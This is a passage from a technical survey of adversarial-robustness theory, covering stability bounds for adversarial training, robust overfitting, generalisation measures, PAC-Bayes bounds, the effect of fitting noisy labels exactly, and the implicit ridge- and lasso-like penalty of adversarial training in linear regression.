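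The first part of this argument fails for the robust loss, because its maximum creates kinks even if the original loss is smooth. For a linear classifier, the term ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero, as *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) points out. Suppose a weight is 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the other, and this term pulls each towards zero by 0.01 per step. After one step the weights are −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them has grown ninefold although both runs used the same example.

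Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, applied a known result for convex losses with kinks. It limits the distance between the runs to the order of

Lα√T + LαT/n.

They also constructed a case in which adversarial training is this unstable, up to constants, even though the clean loss is smooth. The first term doesn't shrink with more data, but it also doesn't depend on ε, so it remains as adversarial training approaches ordinary training.

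Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, solved this problem by measuring how bad the kinks can be. For two slightly different networks, the worst perturbations of the same image are at most 2ε apart. If the gradient used for training changes by at most M per unit change in the input, a step on a shared example can separate the runs by at most 2αMε. Adding up all the steps gives

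gap ≤ 2LαT · (Mε + L/n).

When ε = 0, this is the ordinary bound. With L = M = 1, ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, the adversarial term Mε is about 1,600 times L/n. L = M = 1 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the values of L and M for a real network.

The lower bound from Xiao and colleagues grows like ε√T, and their upper bound grows like εT. For convex losses, the √T upper bound from Xing and colleagues also holds, so growth proportional to T can't continue forever. The √T bound becomes the smaller of the two upper bounds sooner when ε is larger. This may be why robust accuracy in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues fell roughly in proportion to T for small ε and more like √T for large ε, a pattern they left unexplained.

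### Does instability explain late overfitting?

The stability bound has the right general shape. Longer training lets the gap grow but also brings the training loss closer to its minimum. For a fixed step size, Xiao and colleagues bound the sum of the two errors by

2LMε·αT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α,

where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The third term falls with T and the first two rise, so the sum has a minimum. With the illustrative constants above, the best stopping time is about 40 times earlier than in ordinary training. A loss that falls, reaches its lowest point early and then rises is what Rice and colleagues observed.

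Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a constant learning rate of 0.01, with perturbation radii ε from 2/255 to 10/255. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, in line with the bound. But beyond about 10/255, robust overfitting weakens again while the bound keeps rising with ε.

The timing of robust overfitting fits the bound much less well. The bound depends on the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. Under the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, the first 100 epochs contribute about 95% of that sum, but robust overfitting begins only after epoch 100. If accumulated instability caused robust overfitting, cutting the learning rate should slow it down, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite.

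The theory also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Xiao and colleagues give a bound for non-convex losses, with a step size that shrinks like 1/t. If the loss is at most 1 and the other constants are set to 1, this bound exceeds the maximum loss after about 16 steps, while a single pass through CIFAR-10 takes hundreds of steps.

One observation by Xing and colleagues may be more relevant to the end of training. When a network fits a training image almost perfectly, the loss hardly changes around that image, so no direction is clearly best for the adversary. Small changes in the weights can then produce very different perturbations. This would happen only after the network has fitted its training set, which is consistent with the finding that PGD's perturbations become more scattered late in training. Xing and colleagues propose adding noise to the weights and inputs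 during training to keep the algorithm away from kinks.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) averages over data sets instead of taking the worst one, so its bound depends on the data distribution. That could help explain why MNIST shows little robust overfitting at a radius of 0.3, almost ten times the usual radius for CIFAR-10. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) compares ordinary adversarial training with free adversarial training, which takes less compute and updates the perturbations and the weights simultaneously. The bounds suggest that free training may have a smaller generalisation gap.

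*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) replaces the robust loss with a smoothed version called a Moreau envelope. This removes the term in the bound that grows with ε and T, and it reduced robust overfitting in practice. That reduction is some evidence that kinks in the robust loss contribute to the overfitting, although smoothing also regularises the network in other ways.

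Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. When a coordinate of the gradient passes through zero, its sign jumps from −1 to +1, so two almost identical networks can produce very different perturbations. The sign function can't be the only cause, however, because Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting with ℓ2 adversaries, which normally follow the gradient itself rather than its sign.

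In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025), Hosseini, Cao and Sayed extend the stability bound to K computers that each hold N examples and exchange weights with their neighbours. For convex losses, the bound is the same as for a single computer, with KN in place of n. Training across more computers therefore shrinks the L/n term but doesn't change the Mε term.

They tested this with logistic regression on artificial data, using ten computers with ten examples each. The robust gap grew with both ε and T. It was smaller when more computers were connected, which the bound doesn't predict. However, their adversary's perturbations were limited in Euclidean length, and the loss of a linear model then has a kink only where all the weights are zero. Kinks probably had little to do with the growth they measured, so the experiment agrees with the bound but doesn't test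 the mechanism behind it.

### Which measures track the robust gap?

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it were larger for networks that generalise worse. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested this for norms, margins and other quantities that researchers have linked to generalisation. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings, including the architecture, training method, batch size and use of extra data. The robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points, measured with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

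The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between some of these measures and the robust gap. The correlation is 1 if, in every pair of networks, the one with the higher measure has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and about 0 if there is no relation.

| Measure, calculated on the training set where it needs data | Correlation with robust gap |
|---|---|
| Average probability margin on perturbed images | 0.79 |
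| Weight noise that accuracy on perturbed images tolerates | 0.59 |
| Path norm (adds up squared weights along all paths) | 0.35 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | 0.18 |
| Number of parameters | −0.03 |
| Sharpness (rise in loss when the weights change) | −0.07 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.13 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 |
| Size of the loss gradient at clean images | −0.42 |
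| Average loss on perturbed images | −0.78 |

The product of spectral norms, the central factor in the covering-number bound, has almost no relation to the gap. This doesn't fully test the bound, because Kim and colleagues didn't divide the product by the margin. The product of Frobenius norms (the Euclidean lengths of the weight matrices) correlates better with the gap when the architecture is fixed, at 0.37. Norms are hard to compare across architectures because their typical sizes differ.

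The two strongest correlations mostly reflect how well each network fits its training set. A network with a low loss on perturbed training images has a robust training error near zero, so its gap is almost equal to its robust test error. An undefended network fails on nearly all perturbed images in both the training and test sets, so it has a very high loss and a very small gap. Kim and colleagues infer that increasing margins beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. The highest robust test accuracy did occur at a moderate training loss, between 0.5 and 1.0, but this alone doesn't prove that the margins are the cause.

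To reduce this problem, they compared only networks with similar losses on perturbed training images. The correlation was then 0.10 for the product of spectral norms and 0.25 for the path norm. The size of the input gradient had the strongest correlation, at −0.35. The negative sign means that networks whose loss changes faster around clean images tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what a theory based on Lipschitz constants would suggest.

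Results also varied greatly between settings. When Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the standard deviation of the correlation was often above 0.5, so a measure could rank networks correctly in one group and backwards in another. Boundary thickness, a kind of margin based on adversarial examples, tracked the gap well among networks trained with plain adversarial training, the only kind its inventors had tested it on. Its correlation with the gap over all training methods was −0.02.

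Kim and colleagues then examined more than 100 published networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The margins and the input gradient still correlated with the gap, while the path norm had a correlation of only 0.02 on CIFAR-10. A correlation across many networks can therefore depend heavily on which networks the study includes.

Similar problems exist without an adversary. *Position* (2025) reports that many generalisation measures for ordinary deep networks are fragile: small changes in training alter them even though the network's performance hardly changes. It recommends testing every measure for fragility before relying on it.

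*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, compares training methods instead of measures. Across 229 networks trained on seven data sets, adversarial training had a larger generalisation gap than methods that train on random perturbations. This fits the stability argument, since averaging over random perturbations doesn't create the kinks that taking a maximum does. But random perturbations also do less damage, which could also explain the smaller gap. The paper's stability bound for adversarial training doesn't show which explanation is right, because it keeps a term that doesn't shrink with n even when the radius is zero.

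### Can any bound give a useful number?

For error rates, a bound on the gap is non-trivial, or non-vacuous, only if it is below 1. PAC-Bayes bounds have come closest to this for neural networks. They apply to a randomised classifier, which draws its weights from a distribution Q that training has produced. Before seeing the data, the researcher also fixes a reference distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

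average robust error on new data ≤ average robust error in training + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the distribution of weights from P. The averages are over weights drawn from Q. The inequality holds for any error between 0 and 1, so the proof also works for adversarial error.

With 50,000 examples, the square root is below 1 only if the divergence is less than about 100,000. For a network with ten million weights, that is 0.01 per weight. The random variation in the weights therefore has to be large, and the network has to stay robust despite it. The training error is also hard to calculate, because PGD gives only a lower limit on it and a valid guarantee needs an upper limit.

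*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) obtains non-vacuous bounds for majority votes by using an easier definition of error, which averages over perturbations instead of taking the worst one. A classifier that fails on 1% of the perturbations of every image has an averaged error of 1% but a robust error of 100%.

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* derives a bound based on spectral norms, using random weights only as a step in the proof. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) gives rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for linear regression, a much simpler model, and says they may be conservative. For deep networks, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites work by Mustafa and colleagues (2024) on non-vacuous bounds for adversarial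 risk, but these bounds are also for networks with random weights.

Computers may also be able to tighten stability bounds. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, note that stability bounds derived by hand are vacuous even for small networks. They use software that follows training step by step and encloses every set of weights it could produce if one or more examples were replaced. A further argument extends the result from the observed data set to others from the same distribution. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier rigorous ones, and they applied the method to problems as large as training the final classification layer of a language model. So far the method covers only ordinary error. For adversarial training, the software would also have to enclose every perturbation the adversary might choose during training.

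For a single trained network, a test set gives a much better estimate of the error than any of these bounds. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence, as long as nobody used those images to choose the network. The measured robust error can still be too low if the attack misses perturbations that would fool the network.

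## Does fitting noisy training data exactly harm robustness?

Large neural networks can fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones, and still often have low error on unperturbed test inputs. For some models, theorists can prove that this error is close to the best possible. Statisticians had long expected such a fit to predict badly, because it copies the noise along with the signal. Peter Bartlett and colleagues analysed this combination of exact fit and low error in linear regression and named it benign overfitting.

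A function interpolates the data if it reproduces every training label exactly. Interpolation need not increase the clean error, which is the error on unperturbed inputs. Suppose we change a good classifier only at the training inputs, so that it outputs the recorded label there even when that label is wrong. The clean error stays the same because a new input almost never coincides exactly with a training input. But an adversary can move a new input onto a mislabelled training point if one lies within ε of it.

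### Mislabelled points within reach

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that a little label noise can be enough to make every interpolating classifier fail under attack. Their theorem assumes that K balls of radius ε/2 contain a share s of the data. Each ball must contain inputs of only one class and have a probability of at least c/K. If each training label is wrong with probability η, and the number of training examples is at least

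(K/(ηc)) · ln(K/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least s.

With that many examples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled training point, and any other input in the same ball is at most ε away from it. Suppose 100 such balls each hold 1% of the data, and 5% of the labels are wrong. With about 15,200 examples, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains a mislabelled point. An interpolating classifier can then have almost no clean error, but its robust error is 100%.

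Sanyal and colleagues also tested this on networks. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 copies with random pixel noise, and flipped some of the labels. With moderate pixel noise, as the network began to memorise the wrong labels, its error under PGD rose rapidly while its clean test error stayed very low. In the network's last hidden layer, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points. The network learned the correct labels first, and at that stage PGD found far fewer adversarial examples. Adding wrong labels to the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 data sets also raised the robust error much faster than the clean error.

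Adversarial training avoids fitting some of this noise. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, ordinary training fitted every label, but adversarial training at ε = 0.3 left 997 training errors, 994 of them on mislabelled images. Their conclusion that robust training ignores label noise seems too strong. If they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so the network still fitted roughly seven out of eight of them. Adversarial training also tends to misclassify unusual images with correct labels, which lowers clean accuracy.

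### How much vulnerability do wrong labels explain?

Real data may not form balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed this assumption. If N balls of radius ε/2 cover a region that holds a share s of the data, and there are at least

(8N/(sη)) · ln(2N/δ)

training examples, then with probability 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least s/4. The theorem applies to any type of classifier and any training method.

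The difficulty is that N can be very large. With ε = 0.2, covering the cube of all possible MNIST images takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, and Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate is even higher. A smaller region that holds most of the digits would need fewer balls, but nobody knows how many. No general theorem can do much better, because Paleka and Sanyal also describe data on a high-dimensional sphere where some classifier fits every noisy label with almost no robust error, even though the number of training examples grows exponentially with the dimension. The training points are so far apart that each mistake can stay isolated.

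The experiments, by contrast, show strong effects with only 50,000 images. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether a low intrinsic dimension k could explain this. If the number of balls grows like ε⁻ᵏ, then for a fixed training set, the robust error should be the same whenever η·εᵏ is the same. On CIFAR-10, one network had 80% robust error both with 70% label noise at ε = 0.001 and with 10% label noise at ε = 0.004. This requires 4ᵏ = 7, so k would be about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

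The regions that networks misclassify must therefore extend much further than fitting the labels requires. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in the plane. A classifier can misclassify only a tiny interval around one mislabelled point on the line but a much wider region just above it. Many correctly classified points are then vulnerable to a small upward push, even if they are far from the mislabelled point.

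The kind of label noise also matters. Uniform noise, which affects every image with equal probability, is nearly as harmful as noise placed by an adversary to minimize robustness. Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform noise does at least half as much damage if the attack radius is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Human labelling mistakes seem much less harmful. In a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabelled, with about 9% of the labels wrong, a network that fitted every label was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. A network trained with the same rate of uniform noise was clearly less robust. People mostly mislabel unusual images, and few test images lie near those.

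Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason ordinary networks are vulnerable. Undefended networks misclassify nearly all perturbed CIFAR-10 images, although few of the original labels are wrong. Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing wrong labels does not make a network robust.

### The cost of an exact fit in regression

In regression the labels are numbers, and nearly all of them contain some noise. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, worked out what an exact fit costs in this setting. Each label is f(x) + ξ, where f is the true function and ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The inputs fill a d-dimensional cube fairly evenly, and β measures the smoothness of f. The robust error of an estimate g is now a squared distance:

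E[ max over x′ within ε of x of (g(x′) − f(x))² ].

The best estimator has a worst-case robust error of order

ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The attack and the limited data each contribute a separate term, as in the similar bound for classification. When ε is zero, interpolating estimators can achieve the same rate as any others, so an exact fit need not increase the clean error by more than a constant factor.

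Under attack, every interpolating estimator has an additional term:

average over x of E[ max of ξᵢ² over the training points within ε of x ].

To prove this, Peng and Yang consider the case where the true function is zero everywhere. The label of each training point is then pure noise, which an interpolating estimator has to output at that point. The adversary moves the input to the training point within reach that has the largest noise. Choosing different values between the training points can't help, because the damage occurs at the training points themselves. The added term is also no larger than necessary, because a good estimator that changes its output only at the training points achieves the combined rate.

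If N training points are within ε of an input and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected largest squared noise among them grows like 2σ² ln N. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.05 and σ = 1. About a tenth of the training points are then within ε of a typical input. The last column of the table gives the best rate without interpolation for β = 1, ignoring constants.

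| Training examples | Points within reach (N) | Expected largest squared noise | 2 ln N | Best rate without interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 0.0125 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 0.0030 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 25.0 | 27.6 | 0.0025 |

More data makes an exact fit less robust, because the adversary has more noisy points to choose from. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. With enough data, an interpolating estimator has a larger robust error than one that always outputs zero, whose robust error stays bounded.

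An approximate fit has the same problem unless it is quite loose. If an estimator can miss each label by up to δ, the adversary can still exploit any noise beyond δ. Peng and Yang prove that the harm disappears once δ is a large enough multiple of √(log n), which is about the size of the largest noise in the training set. For noticeably smaller δ, the robust error falls more slowly than any power of n, unless ε is so small that most inputs have no training point within the adversary's reach.

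Simulations with one input variable show the same pattern. Peng and Yang compared an ordinary smoothing method with an interpolating one that converges at an optimal rate without attacks. In one test with 80 examples, their clean errors were similar, at 0.072 for the smoother and 0.093 for the interpolator. Under attacks of size ε = 0.05, the errors were 0.158 and 0.827. In another test at ε = 0.1, increasing the number of examples from 80 to 300 lowered the smoother's robust error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolator's from 1.233 to 2.246.

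They also trained a neural network, without adversarial training, to predict the fuel economy of 392 cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the clean error rose by only 14%, while the robust error at ε = 0.1 more than doubled. With all seven predictors the increase was smaller, in line with the theory, because points in more dimensions can spread farther apart.

Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. This is correct when the dimension is fixed and the number of examples grows, but it matters little for photographs. If CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over the cube of possible pixel values, the expected number of training images within 8/255 of a new one would be about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹, and the added term would be practically zero. The logarithmic growth also relies on unbounded noise, whereas a class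 label can only be right or wrong.

### Noise in directions that hardly matter

An exact fit can also be fragile when the training points are far apart. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression with more dimensions than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and Hao and Zhang considered the shortest, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. If an adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the robust error of any weight vector w exceeds its clean error by at least ε²‖w‖₂². Hao and Zhang proved that, when overfitting is benign and the noise isn't too small, the shortest vector's clean error goes to zero as the number of examples grows, but its length ‖w‖₂ goes to infinity.

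For example, suppose the label depends on only one coordinate, which has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. Another million coordinates are irrelevant and have a variance of one millionth each. The labels of the 1,000 training examples contain noise with variance 1. The irrelevant parts of the training inputs each have a length of about 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the model can use them to fit each example's noise separately. This requires weights on the irrelevant coordinates whose squares sum to about 1,000.

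On a new input, these weights add only 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 to the squared error, because the irrelevant coordinates vary little. But an adversary can move the input in the direction of the irrelevant weights, even though natural inputs vary little in that direction. With ε = 0.1, this adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the squared error, while the true signal has a variance of only 1.

Without label noise, fitting the training data exactly would not require the irrelevant coordinates. The shortest interpolating vector would then be at most as long as the true weight vector, so the robust error could not grow without bound. Hao and Zhang prove a similar result for wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training.

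Ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights, solves the problem in this example. A penalty that makes the irrelevant weights 32 times smaller reduces the damage from 10 to about 0.01 and leaves the clean error at about 0.002. This works because the one relevant coordinate varies far more than the others. If the variances and the true weights decline slowly from one direction to the next, Hao and Zhang prove that no ridge penalty can both keep the robust error bounded and keep the clean error within a constant factor of the interpolator's. This trade-off is milder than it sounds, because a clean error many times the interpolator's may still be tiny.

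### Harm without noise, and harm from more parameters

Exact fits can be less robust than regularised ones even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proved this for linear regression on inputs that vary equally in all directions. The adversary in the proof can move an input only in directions that leave the true label unchanged.

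With fewer examples than dimensions, the shortest interpolating vector puts too little weight on the true direction and some weight on irrelevant ones. Both mistakes count equally toward the clean error, but an adversary can exploit only the weight on irrelevant directions. A ridge penalty lowers the weight on the true direction further, but it reduces the weight on irrelevant directions more quickly. A positive penalty therefore minimizes the error under attack, even though the clean error is lowest without a penalty.

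With twice as many dimensions as examples and ε = 0.4, their formula gives a robust error of 0.766 for the interpolator and about 0.746 for the best ridge penalty. With eight times as many dimensions, the interpolator's robust error is 1.09, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. The harm is bounded, so it doesn't conflict with Hao and Zhang's result for noiseless data.

Donhauser and colleagues trained classifiers adversarially against ℓ∞ perturbations, with a ridge penalty. Their data had eight times as many dimensions as examples, and the true label depended on a single coordinate. Once the penalty was low enough to bring the robust training error to zero, lowering it further raised both the clean and the robust test error. Both errors also rose when they trained only on perturbations that could not change the true label, so label noise created by the perturbations can't be the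 whole explanation.

They suggest that training with almost no penalty increases the margin of the worst training example by spreading the classifier's weight over many irrelevant coordinates. This raises ‖w‖₁, which an ℓ∞ adversary exploits. In one experiment, flipping enough training labels to make an exact fit impossible lowered the robust error, though a well-chosen ridge penalty lowered it more.

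The number of parameters is a separate matter from interpolation. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived exact formulas for adversarially trained linear models. The worst-case loss on an example with label y is, up to a constant factor,

(|y − ⟨w, x⟩| + ε‖w‖₂)²,

which is positive for any nonzero w, so these models can't bring the robust training loss to zero. As the number of parameters grows, the test error follows a double-descent curve whose peak moves towards larger models as ε increases. The lowest error occurs before the peak.

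That alone is weak evidence about large networks, because in a linear model the number of parameters equals the input dimension, and small models can be best even without an adversary. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) separated the number of parameters from the input dimension by studying two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer. Infinitely wide networks had the lowest error without an attack, but extra width often raised the error under attack. With three times as many examples as dimensions and ε of at least 1, adversarial training did worse at every width than always predicting zero.

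This seems to clash with the law of robustness, which implies that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters. But a small model can be smooth if it doesn't fit the data exactly. Trained image classifiers are harder for this theory to explain, since Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust. A random first layer can't learn robust features, which may be why networks with one behave differently.

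### Exact fits that stay robust

Other theorems describe adversarially trained models that overfit and still resist attacks on new data. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) studied linear classifiers on two clusters with light-tailed noise, such as Gaussian noise. They proved that under moderate perturbations, adversarial training can bring both clean and robust error close to the best possible, even though the classifier has fitted noisy training data.

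A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs have a million coordinates, the cluster centres are μ and −μ with ‖μ‖₂ = 100, and the noise in each coordinate has variance 1. Of 1,000 training examples, 100 have the wrong label. We can build a weight vector by multiplying each example by its recorded label, then by 0.002 if that label is right or 0.01 if it is wrong, and summing the results. This vector is 0.8μ plus noise, and its length is about 141.

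This classifier fits all 1,000 recorded labels, even if an adversary moves each training input by 10. The margin is about 2,000 on the mislabelled examples and 10,000 on the others, and the attack reduces it by only 1,410. New inputs have an average margin of 8,000 for their true labels, so an adversary would have to move a typical one by about 57 to change its classification. The wrong labels do no serious harm because the training points are about 1,400 apart and the signal is much stronger than the attack.

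In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for a simplified vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Attention, which sets the weight of each patch, is the part that training has to adjust. In their data, one patch contains a signal μ that determines the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates. The adversary can move every patch by up to ε.

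The main conditions concern the strength of the signal and the size of the attack:

- If n‖μ‖₂² is at least of order s²d, and ε is below about ‖μ‖₂ divided by a logarithm of the attention layer's width, the network learns to attend to the signal.
- For larger ε, up to order ‖μ‖₂, the attention hardly changes and the network behaves like a linear model. It can still succeed, but it needs a stronger signal or more examples.

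In both cases the robust training loss falls close to zero, and the robust error on new data is at most

exp( −C·(‖μ‖₂ − ε)²/s² ),

where C is a constant. An attack half as long as the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter, so a bound of one in a hundred million for the clean error becomes 1% for the robust error. As ε approaches ‖μ‖₂, the bound becomes useless.

All the labels in this model are correct, and the network overfits to random patches, so the theorem doesn't show that a transformer can memorise wrong labels safely.

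### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The results of Sanyal, Paleka, Peng and their co-authors depend on the distances between points. If noisy training points lie within ε of most new inputs, no interpolating model can be robust, however it is trained. The positive theorems avoid this by assuming that the training points are far apart in a space with many more dimensions than examples.

Distance isn't enough, though, because Hao and Zhang's training points are far apart too. Suppose a linear model stores label noise in weights u, in directions where natural inputs have standard deviation s. These weights typically change the prediction on a clean input by s‖u‖₂, while an adversary can use them to change it by ε‖u‖₂. In the example with a million irrelevant coordinates, s was 0.001 and ε was 0.1, so the attack could change the prediction 100 times as much as natural variation typically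 did. In the cluster example the ratio was 10, and the signal was large enough to outweigh the attack's effect. A low clean error is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the attack is much larger than natural variation in the directions that store the noise.

The papers also judge an exact fit by different standards. Chen and colleagues ask whether its robust error comes close to the minimum, while Donhauser and colleagues ask whether a regularised model would do better. An exact fit can come close to the minimum and still do worse than a regularised model.

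CIFAR-10 satisfies neither set of assumptions well. Its images are too far apart for the results about nearby noisy points to apply directly. It also has only 3,072 dimensions for 50,000 training images, whereas the vision-transformer theorem needs the dimension to exceed the square of the number of examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks similarly requires far more dimensions than data points. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so photographs vary little in many directions that an adversary can use, as in Hao and Zhang's model. The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 is more direct evidence. It shows that at least the last part of their network's fit was not benign.

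## Which kinds of regularisation reduce robust overfitting?

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a ridge penalty, which penalises large weights. In the linear models studied by Hao and Zhang and by Donhauser and colleagues, training with a ridge penalty often gave a more robust model than fitting the data exactly. For neural networks, early stopping is the baseline that other methods need to beat. Adversarial training also has a regularising effect, which we can calculate exactly for linear regression.

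### The penalty inside adversarial training

In linear regression, an adversary who adds δ to an input x changes the prediction by ⟨w, δ⟩. If δ has size at most ε, the largest possible change is ε‖w‖\*. Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, meaning the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over all perturbations of size 1 or less. When the attack limits the change to each coordinate, the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, and when it limits the Euclidean length, the dual norm is ‖w‖₂. The adversary moves the prediction further from the label, so

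worst-case squared loss = ( |y − ⟨w, x⟩| + ε‖w‖\* )².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use this identity to compare adversarial training with older methods. Let rᵢ be the residual of example i, which is its label minus the prediction. The average worst-case loss over the training set is then

average of rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖\* · (average of |rᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖\*².

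The first term is ordinary least squares, and the other two penalise large weights. Lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared residual and ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂², both with a fixed λ. In adversarial training, the strength of the middle term depends on the average residual, so it weakens as the fit improves.

Under some conditions this difference disappears. Suppose all labels are positive, every input coordinate averages zero over the training set, and the weights are so small that no prediction exceeds its label. Each |rᵢ| is then yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, and their average is the average label, whichever such weights are chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues show that ℓ∞ adversarial training then has the same solution as lasso for some λ, and similar reasoning connects ℓ2 adversarial training with ridge regression. On data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training and lasso produced almost indistinguishable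 weights. Both methods set many weights to zero, which *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already noted for adversarial training.

The dependence on the residuals is also an advantage, because a good λ for lasso grows with the noise level of the labels, which people rarely know in advance. In adversarial training, noisier labels produce larger residuals and so a stronger penalty, without any change to ε. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for ℓ∞ adversarial training in which a suitable ε doesn't depend on the noise level, though the bound covers predictions only at the training inputs.

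### When adversarial training still fits the noise

A built-in penalty might seem to rule out an exact fit to noisy labels, but it doesn't if ε is small. Ribeiro and colleagues consider data with more dimensions than examples, where many weight vectors fit every label. They prove that for every ε up to a threshold, adversarial training returns the same solution, the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖\*. Above the threshold, it no longer fits the data exactly. The threshold is

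1 / (n · max |αᵢ|),

where the numbers αᵢ maximise the sum of αᵢyᵢ under the condition that the sum of αᵢxᵢ has size at most 1, measured in the same norm as the attack.

A single example with y = 1 and an input x of Euclidean length 1 shows why the change is abrupt. The best weights are a multiple a·x of the input, and the square root of the worst-case loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. If ε is below 1, raising a from 0 to 1 reduces the first term faster than it increases the second, so the best choice is a = 1, an exact fit, whereas if ε is above 1, it is a = 0. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which only approaches 1 as λ shrinks. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, adversarial training also reached an exact fit as soon as ε fell to the threshold.

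The earlier example based on Hao and Zhang's theorem had 1,000 noisy labels, one relevant coordinate and a million irrelevant ones. For an ℓ2 adversary, the formula gives a threshold of about 32/(1,000 × 3.2) = 0.01, where 32 is the length of the interpolating weights and 3.2 is the largest noise in any label. Adversarial training with a radius below this threshold gives the same fragile solution as ordinary training, in which the squares of the irrelevant weights add up to about 1,000. At ε = 0.1, that sum falls to about 0.2, and the damage that an attack of size 0.1 does through these weights falls from 10 to about 0.002.

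### How the penalty changes during training

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) gives exact equations for adversarial training with SGD on linear models with Gaussian inputs, in the high-dimensional limit. For least squares, the loss evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary training with a learning rate and ridge penalty that adapt during training. If training converges, it reaches the ridge regression solution with λ equal to the final value of this penalty.

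A short calculation shows where the two adjustments come from. If the residuals are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the average of |r| is about 0.8s, and the average worst-case loss is

s² + 1.6·ε·s·‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

The gradient of this expression is the gradient of s² multiplied by 1 + 0.8ε‖w‖₂/s, plus the gradient of a ridge penalty of strength ε² + 0.8εs/‖w‖₂. The multiplier effectively scales the learning rate. If ε = 0.1 and the weights have length 1, then as s falls from 1 to 0.01, the multiplier grows from 1.08 to 9 and the penalty strength falls from 0.09 to about 0.011. A learning rate that works well early on can therefore become too high near a good fit. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights, whereas such a rate exists for ordinary least squares without label noise.

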